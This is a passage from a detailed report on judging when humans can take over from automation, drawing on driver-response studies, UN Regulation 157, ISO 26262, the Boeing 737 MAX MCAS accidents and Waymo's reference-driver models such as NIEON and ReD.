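so T1 cancels out. If the annotator marks it too early, the available time and the response time grow by the same amount. The driver will look slow, but the verdict on whether they acted in time will not change.

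For a hypothetical driver, the judge has no observed E and must predict it from the model:

E = T1 + 0.63 + 0.47 × (T2 − T1) = 0.63 + 0.53 × T1 + 0.47 × T2.

If the annotator marks T1 0.3 seconds too early, the model's driver brakes 0.16 seconds too early, a difference of nearly 5 m at 30 m/s. In the truck example, that would raise the margin from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds and make the crash look easier to avoid than it was. The error would partly cancel if the annotators had made the same mistake in the data used to fit the line. A stricter procedure would be to stop each video at successive moments, mix in clips where nothing happens, and ask people who don't know the ending what they expect next.

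A computer can do something similar. In Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, a model trained on real traffic predicts where each road user will be, as a spread of probabilities. The simplest measure of surprise compares what happened at time t with a prediction made h seconds earlier:

surprise = −log P(what happened).

An event's surprise is about 0.1 if the model assigned it a 90% chance and 4.6 if the model assigned it a 1% chance. The model makes its prediction before the outcome occurs, so knowledge of the outcome can't affect the prediction. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also propose a measure that is closer to a warning, because it ignores information confirming the model's prediction and rises only when a previously unlikely outcome becomes more likely.

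The analyst still has to choose h, the age of the prediction, and the level of surprise that counts as a warning. The choice of h can shift the first warning. In the two events that Dinparastdjadid and colleagues analysed, a sudden cut-in and a sudden stop, surprise began to rise earlier when the prediction was older. They picked both events because something surprising happened in them. The model also works from a self-driving car's sensors, which measure positions more precisely than a person can, so its surprise is closer to that of a pooled-evidence observer than to a driver's.

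### How long people take when the car asks

Researchers have timed many responses to takeover requests, which provide a clear starting point for measurement that ordinary traffic lacks. Liang and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases from the literature, with a mean response time of 2.72 seconds. They calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers. Much of the difference may be due to the manufacturers' use of professional test drivers, who expect trouble. If so, the lower mean is a poor guide to how quickly customers would respond.

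The average takeover time is the wrong number for deciding whether a particular person could have acted. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so many drivers need much longer than the mean. These drivers are also hard to identify in advance. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, find that current methods still handle individual differences in experience, cognitive ability and physiological response poorly.

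Even a perfect profile of the driver would leave most of the uncertainty. In the steering experiment, Mole and colleagues attributed about 61% of the variability in their predictions to differences between responses by the same driver, and about 35% to differences between drivers. An investigator who tests the actual driver in a simulator after a crash will therefore get a range of response times, and the driver's response time in the crash could have been anywhere in that range.

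A human supervisor also needs time to regain control after starting to respond. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measures these two stages separately in 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers took 1.95 to 5.55 seconds to press the takeover button, with a mean of 3.12. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the vehicle, and 21.2 seconds in the slowest case. Neither visibility nor the gap to the vehicle ahead significantly affected how long drivers took to press the button. This fits the surprise framework if the drivers were responding to the request and not to the road, although other takeover studies have found that people take longer when they have more time.

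A takeover request can also come too late to help, leaving a driver who waits for it no better off than one whose car fails silently. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two production-style systems on real roads. Cars drifting out of their lane issued a request about half a second before they crossed the line, which is less than the 0.63 seconds that Engström and colleagues' model allows for evidence that arrives all at once.

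### Watching a failure without recognising it

The clearest evidence that silent failures are hard to recognise comes from a test track. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at the carmaker Volvo, report three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to intervene.

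Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The figure covers both objects, and some drivers may have thought a bag not worth braking for. Still, Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act, and that looking at the threat did not give them that understanding.

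The standards give very different results for these 21 drivers. They were looking at the conflict, so judged by their gaze alone, they meet the definition of the human who is never distracted. They fall short of the careful person, who would have taken the instructions seriously. But when more than a quarter of instructed, watchful drivers fail in the same way, a manufacturer can anticipate the failure better than any of the drivers can. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers must either build automation that does not rely on the driver or ensure that drivers have no doubt that they are the ones driving.

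The surprise framework explains how someone can look straight at a stationary car and not brake. A supervisor who trusts the automated car expects the obstacle to look larger before the car brakes, so nothing surprises them until it fails to brake, and by then little time is left.

Automation also takes away information that drivers get from steering. A person who turns the wheel knows what the car should do next and can notice at once if it does something else. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* suggests that without this information drivers are less certain of the car's path, which may be why they look further ahead. This is consistent with an experiment by Hussain and colleagues, in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it, as Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) report in *Hazard perception in manual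 and hands-off Level 2 driving*.

Lee and colleagues tested whether supervisors anticipate hazards in town traffic. In a motion simulator, 48 people drove a street at 30 mph by day and after dark, both by hand and with hands-off automation. Pedestrians walked towards the road and sometimes stepped into it, and oncoming cars sometimes turned across the driver's path. Most people reacted before the potential hazard became a real one when driving by hand, but tended to react afterwards when using automation. The researchers had told them that the system could not detect or respond to hazards, so they had no reason to wait and see whether the car would brake.

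Many people driving by hand react to a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. A judge who compares a supervisor with such drivers will therefore put the first warning earlier than one who compares the supervisor with other supervisors, even if both avoid hindsight completely.

The difficulty also arises outside driving. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulation. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb. In both groups, it handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six without any alert.

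Students whose automation normally resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the ones it missed than students with less automation. The proportion they caught did not differ significantly between the groups, so the main drawback of the extra automation was delay. Whether that delay matters depends on the time available. A supervisor may have 12 seconds to spare when two aircraft are converging slowly, but a car at motorway speed travels about 360 m in that time. The students with less automation also raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to act on weak evidence.

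Griffiths and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the operators, students who rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement every three minutes. When a student's workload or fatigue rose above their own average, they became less likely to catch the next conflict the automation missed. Higher trust than usual was associated with better detection. An earlier experiment by the same group, with the more capable automation, had found that rising trust slowed people down and that fatigue sometimes sped them up, but neither result appeared again. An investigator therefore has little basis for arguing that a particular operator must have been slow because they trusted the machine too much.

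### What simulators cannot show

Most of these numbers come from simulators, where failures are far more common than in the systems people use. The students faced a missed conflict about every 15 minutes. In the steering experiment, every trial contained a fault, though some were negligible, and drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. The drivers knew what kind of fault to expect and that it would come within seconds. Their results are close to the best a human can do, so a judge who applies them to someone who has driven for a year without a failure will expect too much.

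Repetition changes behaviour within a single session as well. When Engström and colleagues compared their model with the four simulator studies, they used only the first event for each driver, because after one emergency people partly expect the next. An experiment can therefore collect only one fully surprising failure per participant, so good data requires many participants. Victor and colleagues came closer to ordinary use with a real car and half an hour of uneventful driving, but that is too short to form the habits of someone who supervises the same car every day.

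Liang and colleagues found that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Drivers might be more watchful or brake sooner in a real car because they could be hurt, but a long run of safe journeys might have the opposite effect.

Recordings of everyday driving avoid these problems but lack other data. SHRP2 recorded real emergencies and where drivers were looking, but little about the positions of other road users. Fleets of self-driving cars record their surroundings in detail, but not where people in nearby cars are looking. Engström and colleagues call for public data that include both road users' positions and drivers' gaze. To be useful for studying supervisors, the data would also have to include what the automation was doing and what the driver had learned to expect from it.

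## Fixing the takeover point in advance in cars and aircraft

Before there is any accident to learn from, designers and regulators have to decide when a human can take over. They use the foresight standard, but apply it to an assumed driver or pilot. The assumption also affects the machine's design, because engineers don't have to build in protection against a fault they expect the driver or pilot to handle.

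### The ten-second rule for automated lane keeping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 130 km/h on motorway-type roads. The driver may use the car's screens for other activities until the car issues a takeover request, so the driver is a fallback user, not a supervisor. The requirements for the car depend on why it needs the driver to take over.

| Situation | When the car requests a takeover | If the driver does not respond |
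|---|---|---|
| Planned event, such as the motorway exit | Early enough to stop before the event | The car starts to stop itself, at the earliest 10 s after the request |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a truck | On detection | The same |
| Failure that keeps the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection | The same |
| Severe failure, such as loss of the brakes or power supply | Immediately on detection | The car may start to stop itself at once |
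| Imminent collision | The car does not wait for the driver | The car brakes, and may swerve, by itself |

The regulation took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record, and these rules come from the version in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements on topics such as lane changes and magnetic interference, but none of the summaries mentions the ten seconds.

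For a planned event such as an exit, the regulation requires the car to request a takeover early enough to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m while it waits ten seconds for the driver. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², normally the hardest braking the regulation allows for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 m to stop. A car that holds its speed during the wait must therefore request the takeover at least 524 m before the exit.

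An unplanned event is one that the car cannot predict but that designers can expect to happen eventually. The driver may have less than ten seconds before the trouble starts. A car that detects missing lane markings 200 m ahead at 130 km/h will reach them in 5.5 seconds. Until the driver takes over, the system has to keep driving and handle whatever it encounters.

Ten seconds is also a minimum, and a carmaker may let the car wait longer. Within four seconds of the request, the car must intensify its warning and add a signal that the driver can feel. The driver can still take over while the car is braking to a stop, which takes another nine seconds from 130 km/h at 4 m/s². With the minimum wait, that gives the driver about 19 seconds, but some drivers in takeover experiments needed more than 20 to regain control. The car would then stop without them, possibly in a live motorway lane.

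The car must also monitor whether the driver can respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. Sleep is harder to detect, and the system may count a driver as available for up to 30 seconds after the last signs of alertness, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. It can then warn the driver for 15 seconds before it issues the request, and it must wait at least ten more before it begins the manoeuvre to stop the car. If it uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waits only the minimum ten, a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 km with a sleeping driver before the manoeuvre begins.

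The regulation's introduction states that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision. An investigator therefore can't assume that a driver who grabbed the wheel in the last second had control of the car.

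The main gap is silent failure, in which the car never issues the takeover request that starts the ten seconds. The regulation requires the system to check itself continuously and to recognise every situation in which a human must take over, but it can't guarantee that the system will do so.

Newer rules rely less on fixed numbers. In June 2026, a UN forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to its member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

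*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review by the law firm Sidley, found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft global technical regulation. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), both texts rely more on monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe, than on pass/fail tests. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, adds that a car with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. This approach gives the manufacturer more freedom to choose the takeover time and more responsibility for defending it.

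### Rating a fault by the share of drivers who can cope

Engineers using ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, instead estimate how many people would avoid harm if a particular fault occurred in a particular driving situation. They call this controllability, and it can include the actions of other people at risk, such as a pedestrian who jumps back.

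To assign a class, engineers first describe the fault and the situation, for example a sudden loss of braking on a motorway. They then work out what the driver would have to do to avoid harm and estimate how many drivers would manage it. Under the standard, they must assume a driver who is fit to drive, licensed and law-abiding, but they must also consider foreseeable misuse. This driver is close to the careful person described earlier.

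| Class | Share expected to avoid harm | Drivers needed in a test if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | – |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% or more | 29 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None, because the design gets no credit for the driver |

The last column follows from elementary statistics. If a share p of all drivers can cope, the chance that n randomly chosen drivers all cope is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the share is at least p, an experimenter needs

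pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p.

In practice, the standard requires less. Its guidance accepts a test in which 20 out of 20 drivers succeed as evidence for C2, although that result only supports the claim that about 85% of drivers would succeed. For C1, the class that assumes the most driver skill, the guidance describes a test as impractical because of the number of drivers needed, and lets engineers rely on expert judgement instead.

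Controllability helps determine how strict the engineering must be. Engineers combine it with the severity of the harm and how often the driving situation arises to get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least strict, to D. For a fault that could kill, in a situation that drivers meet all the time, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. An engineer who overestimates drivers' ability to control the vehicle will therefore specify a less reliable machine.

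Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment shows how easily such a rating could be wrong. Only 72% of the instructed, watchful drivers avoided the stationary object, a rate that falls in C3, though C2 might have seemed a safe guess for them. The comparison is loose, because ISO 26262 deals with faults and the Volvo drivers met a limit of the system's design, but the drivers' task was the same.

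### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a design depends on assumptions about people that turn out to be unrealistic. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

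MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It switched on when either of two sensors measured too high an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so one faulty sensor could trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. They had to use two cutout switches on the central control stand to stop it permanently.

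According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected that if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't, pilots would readily recognise the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls. Boeing also expected them to act immediately to relieve the control forces, without needing exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure they had learned, which included using the cutout switches.

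These assumptions matched US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations and guidance. The guidance described the pilot's action as "immediate" and treated the extra forces as too brief to matter. A US House committee's 2020 final report on the 737 MAX puts the assumed response time at four seconds. The committee also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

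Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", meaning that it should occur only rarely and might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The classification determined how reliable the equipment had to be and what procedures and training pilots needed. Under certification guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have made it hard to justify software that one bad sensor could activate. As with controllability in cars, confidence in the human led to less strict requirements for the equipment.

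Boeing had checked its assumptions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The trim wheel turned, the controls grew heavy and the nose went down. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not get the other warnings it would have caused.

### What the crews faced

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor reading about 20° higher than the right one. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake to warn of a stall. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. All this happened before MCAS activated. The first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's altitude and later its speed.

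When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered it every time, but not fully in the last few cases, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

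A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the plane's previous flight. They countered several of the movements before they noticed that the plane was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

In an emergency directive after the Lion Air crash, the FAA described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar failure, in which the left sensor read 59° higher than the right. The captain's column shook, his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and a general caution alert came on.

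MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain began to trim the nose up. After MCAS moved the stabiliser a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them. The plane was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. According to the flight data, the switches were on again about half a minute before impact. Five seconds after two brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

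Slow reactions alone do not explain these accidents. The Ethiopian captain's first trim input came about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move, three times the assumed four seconds, though he may have been pulling on the column earlier. But the Lion Air crew overrode MCAS more than 20 times, and each takeover lasted only until MCAS acted again. The crew needed to work out that one system was causing the movements and that they could switch it off.

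The Lion Air crew had very different amounts of time under the two standards. With hindsight, they had more than six minutes to move two switches after MCAS resumed. Under the foresight standard, their time to stop MCAS for good started only when the evidence pointed to the stabiliser clearly enough for a crew to pick it out from the other warnings. Boeing intended its simulator test to predict what a crew would do, but the test gave pilots the relevant signs without the other warnings, which made the problem clearer to them than it would be to a real crew.

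The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. If 90% of crews would respond that way, and the crews were independent, the chance of all three failing to do so would be one in a thousand. The calculation leaves out any crews who dealt with the same fault at once and went unrecorded, but it is still strong evidence against the assumption. Boeing did have reasons for its assumptions, since pilots were trained in the runaway stabiliser procedure and the crew on the flight before the Lion Air accident eventually used the right switches.

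### What changed after the accidents

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the assumptions used to certify the MAX differed from what the crews experienced, with several alarms going off at once. In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA without analysing the pilots' actions.

Two of the recommendations concerned existing designs, one covering the 737 MAX and the other all other large passenger aircraft certified in the United States. Where a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to an unwanted control movement, the NTSB wanted it to consider every alert that might accompany the fault, and to change the design, procedures or training if pilots might not respond as assumed. In a third recommendation, the NTSB asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, because their aircraft might depend on the same assumptions.

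The other four concerned methods and equipment. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then to write those methods into its rules. It also asked for design standards for displays that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts come on at once, and then a requirement to install them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that manufacturers had no method for estimating how likely human error was with a given design.

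The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after requiring changes to MCAS. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required revised checklists and new training. A crew that never thinks to use the cutout switches should now be able to keep flying, so the design depends much less on a quick diagnosis.

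In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring new airliner designs, from the end of 2022, to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide what to do first. Congress later exempted two versions of the MAX that were still awaiting certification, on condition that the MAX got other safety improvements. Those versions kept the older style of alerting.

### A time, a condition or a share of people

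The rules for cars and aircraft specify the takeover point as a fixed time, a condition that triggers the takeover, or the share of people who must take over successfully.

A fixed time is easy to specify and test. But people's response times depend on the situation, as the driving experiments showed, and a single number can be too short for a confusing failure and longer than an emergency allows. A fixed time is most defensible under Regulation 157, because the car has to act safely when the time runs out. The number then determines how long the car waits for the driver, and the passengers' safety depends much less on whether the driver responds in time. The original MCAS had no such fallback, so the stabiliser kept moving if the pilots took longer than four seconds.

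A triggering condition adapts better to events. Regulation 157 requires a takeover request as soon as the car detects a failure, and the procedure for a runaway stabiliser also depends on a triggering condition. Someone still has to recognise the condition. Boeing expected pilots to recognise "continuous" unwanted movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts of about ten seconds and paused after the pilots trimmed against it, so what the crews saw matched the description poorly. Designers can reduce this problem by defining the condition by what a person will see and hear, and by testing it with all the other alerts present. Better still, the machine can identify the condition and give the person instructions, although this won't help with a failure that the machine can't detect.

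Requiring only a certain share of people to cope with a fault means accepting that some will fail, and even a high share can leave many accidents. If a fault occurs 1,000 times a year across a fleet of cars and 90% of drivers cope, 100 still come to harm. ISO 26262 therefore combines the share with severity and exposure, so that engineers have to make the more dangerous faults rarer. This works only if the estimated share is about right, and a small test can't establish that for a rare failure or for people unlike the participants.

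Regulators are still deciding how much evidence to ask for. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to the draft guidance under the new UN rules on testing how fallback users respond. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the revised text drops references to the number of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. It encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and why they tested that many.

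The 737 MAX supports the emphasis on scenarios. If Boeing had put 299 crews through its simulator test and all of them had succeeded, it would have shown that at least 99% of crews could handle a moving stabiliser without the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the accident crews faced. A realistic scenario also needs to be tested on enough people. If five drivers take a test and all succeed, the true share of drivers who would succeed could still be as low as 55%, and a regulator can't see that if the manufacturer reports only its scenarios.

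## Models of what a careful human driver could have prevented

When another vehicle cuts in close ahead on a motorway, an automated car has no time to hand over control. Regulation 157 leaves such emergencies to the automation. Regulators still compare the automation with a human by asking whether a competent person driving manually would have avoided the crash. To answer this, engineers use a computer model of such a person, called a reference driver.

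These models represent a traffic situation as the positions and speeds of the vehicles over time. A simulation then puts the reference driver in the automated car's place. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated car has to avoid it too. Otherwise, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the automated car only has to make the impact less severe.

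A reference driver is a software model that applies a foresight standard. At each moment it responds only to what has happened so far, so knowledge of the outcome can't affect its response. But people choose its reaction time, braking and starting speed, and any of these can change the verdict. The model also represents someone driving by hand from the start. A supervisor first has to realise that the automation will not act, so the reference driver may prevent a crash that no supervisor could have prevented by taking over.

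### The two drivers in Regulation 157

An annex to the regulation contains two reference driver models as guidance for three motorway situations: a vehicle cuts in from the next lane, a vehicle ahead moves out and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes. Both models can brake but not steer, so a crash that only a swerve would avoid counts as unpreventable.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, describe how each model handles a cut-in. The first model treats sideways movement by the other car of up to 0.375 m from the lane centre as normal wandering. Once the car moves further, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to reach the brake. It then brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s², which is close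 to an emergency stop. The regulation gives no reasons for these values, though the Japanese carmakers' association has published some background.

The 1.15-second delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide, both cars are 1.9 m wide and start in the middle of their lanes, and the time to collision is already under 2 seconds. The other car is in the way once it has moved 1.6 m sideways.

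| Sideways speed of the other car | Time until it is in the way | Time until the first model brakes | The model brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | 1.3 s before the car is in the way |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.6 s | 1.5 s | 0.1 s before |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.4 s | 0.3 s after |

The delay also determines which crashes count as preventable. Suppose the automated car is travelling 10 m/s faster than the other car in the fastest cut-in. The gap shrinks by 14 m before the model brakes and by another 9.5 m before the two speeds match. The model therefore avoids a crash only if the gap was at least 23.5 m when the other car began to cut in. A driver who braked just as hard but half a second sooner would need only 18.5 m. If the gap was 20 m, the crash would count as unpreventable under the regulation's first model, although this driver would have prevented it.

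The second model is the Fuzzy Safety Model. Its developers present it in Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. They objected that the regulation's original models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas a defensive driver eases off early to stay out of an emergency. Their model predicts the paths of both vehicles and checks whether they might conflict. It then gives the situation two scores between 0 and 1, one for a risk that is still developing and one for an imminent crash. While the second score is zero, the braking is

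deceleration = 4 m/s² × developing-risk score.

A score of 0.25 produces gentle braking of 1 m/s². Once the imminent-crash score rises above zero, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s².

Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of crashes that count as unpreventable. They compared four models with real traffic data and judged their own the most suitable. An amendment then added their model to the regulation. This model sets a stricter standard for the automated car, because the car has to avoid every crash that the reference driver avoids.

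### Testing the models on real near-crashes

Mattas and colleagues had tested the models on everyday motorway traffic recorded by drone. Olleja and colleagues wanted to know how the models would perform in emergencies, so they used 38 near-crashes from SHRP2, a US project that recorded volunteers' driving. In each one, a slower vehicle cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

The researchers reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. The other vehicle kept to its recorded path. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

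| | Human drivers | First model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Median start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| How often | – | later in 27 of 34 events | earlier in 28 of 38 events |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

The first model did not brake in four events, none of which led to a crash. It hit the other car in three of the 24 events where braking mattered. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm.

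The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away. It also often reacted in everyday traffic to vehicles that never crossed the lane marking. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is neither competent nor careful and that the Fuzzy Safety Model may be overly careful.

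The evidence is stronger against the first model than against the second. SHRP2 identified near-crashes mainly by hard braking or swerving, so a driver who saw the cut-in coming and eased off would rarely appear in the data. The volunteers were also young, with two-thirds of those in the 38 events under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers. Olleja and colleagues believe the sample represents average drivers or slightly worse. A careful driver ought to brake sooner than these people did, which makes the first model's late braking harder to justify and some of the second model's early braking easier to justify.

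The human drivers' perfect record should also be read with caution, because the researchers studied only events in which the drivers had avoided a collision. This selection probably had little effect, since only three of the original 685 cut-ins were crashes.

If the reference driver is too slow, an automated car can crash where an ordinary person would not and still meet the benchmark. If the reference driver is too cautious, the benchmark will count some crashes as preventable that no human could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly within its lane and darts across a second or two later. A model that slowed at the drift would be safe, but a careful person would have had no reason to slow. Such a strict benchmark may be good policy for machines, but it would be an unfair measure of what a person should have done, because it treats a nearly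 always harmless movement as a warning.

As a remedy, they propose making the response depend on urgency, such as how soon the other car will cross into the lane, and testing the models on crashes as well as near-crashes. They also suggest considering Waymo's approach.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It uses the surprise-based framework described earlier to determine when the driver responds, so the driver responds faster when evidence of danger builds up quickly. This corrects the main fault of the first Regulation 157 model.

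In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON to test Waymo's own system. They started with reconstructions of fatal crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a taxi service. They then simulated Waymo's system and NIEON, each in turn, as the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden move. They left out crashes in which another vehicle would have hit the car from behind, which left sixteen conflicts.

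| | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON did not prevent six of the sixteen crashes, but it made five of them less severe and had no effect on the sixth. By this benchmark, a human could not have prevented those six, though Waymo's system prevented at least two of them.

A difference of two crashes is weak evidence that the system is better at preventing them. If two equally good drivers had different outcomes in only two conflicts, there would be a 50% chance that the same driver did better in both. The injury figures are more persuasive, because Scanlon and colleagues report a lower risk for Waymo's system in every conflict. But Waymo built the system, the reference driver and the test, and has a commercial interest in the result.

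The paper describes NIEON as a driver who "does not exist in the human population", because nobody is always attentive. This makes the benchmark demanding, but it is also lenient because it measures only how well a driver avoids a collision once an emergency has begun. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish this from avoiding a conflict, which means driving so that the emergency never arises. NIEON copies the tested car's behaviour, including its speed, until the conflict starts, even if the car was going too fast for the street.

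In June 2026, Waymo and researchers at TU Delft in the Netherlands published a successor to NIEON in *Nature Communications*, which Waymo calls ReD (Reference Driver). It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. NIEON mainly models when a person would respond, while ReD also models how the driver's beliefs change as the situation develops, how the driver deals with uncertainty about what others intend, and whether the driver brakes, swerves or both. ReD needs no human annotators, which removes the risk that someone who knows the outcome will mark the first warning too early. It can also run on thousands of scenarios.

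Waymo states that ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risk and avoids entering a conflict. That would fill the gap NIEON leaves, but the announcement includes no figures on how well ReD does this. The praise in the announcement comes from a TU Delft researcher on the project and from Karl Friston, who created active inference. Friston is outside the company, but he is not a neutral judge of his own theory's usefulness.

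Waymo has released the research code under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including benchmarking for publication. University researchers could therefore test ReD as Olleja and colleagues tested the Regulation 157 models. This would show whether ReD brakes at about the same time as real drivers in an emergency. It would reveal little about anticipation, because the emergency had already begun in every event.

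An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in four US cities, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, though differences in which crashes are reportable to police may explain part of that gap. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) caution that the data reflect limited operating conditions.

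Unlike NIEON, crash rates reflect the conflicts that a car never got into. But they don't validate either of Waymo's reference drivers. They also can't show whether a human would have prevented a particular crash, because a fleet that is much safer than human drivers overall can still hit someone whom a careful driver would have avoided.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

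The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest account of the collision. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

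Nobody could have taken over the car. It had no safety driver, and the remote worker in Michigan who called the emergency services after the collision could advise the car but not drive it. The car therefore has to be compared with an imagined human driver.

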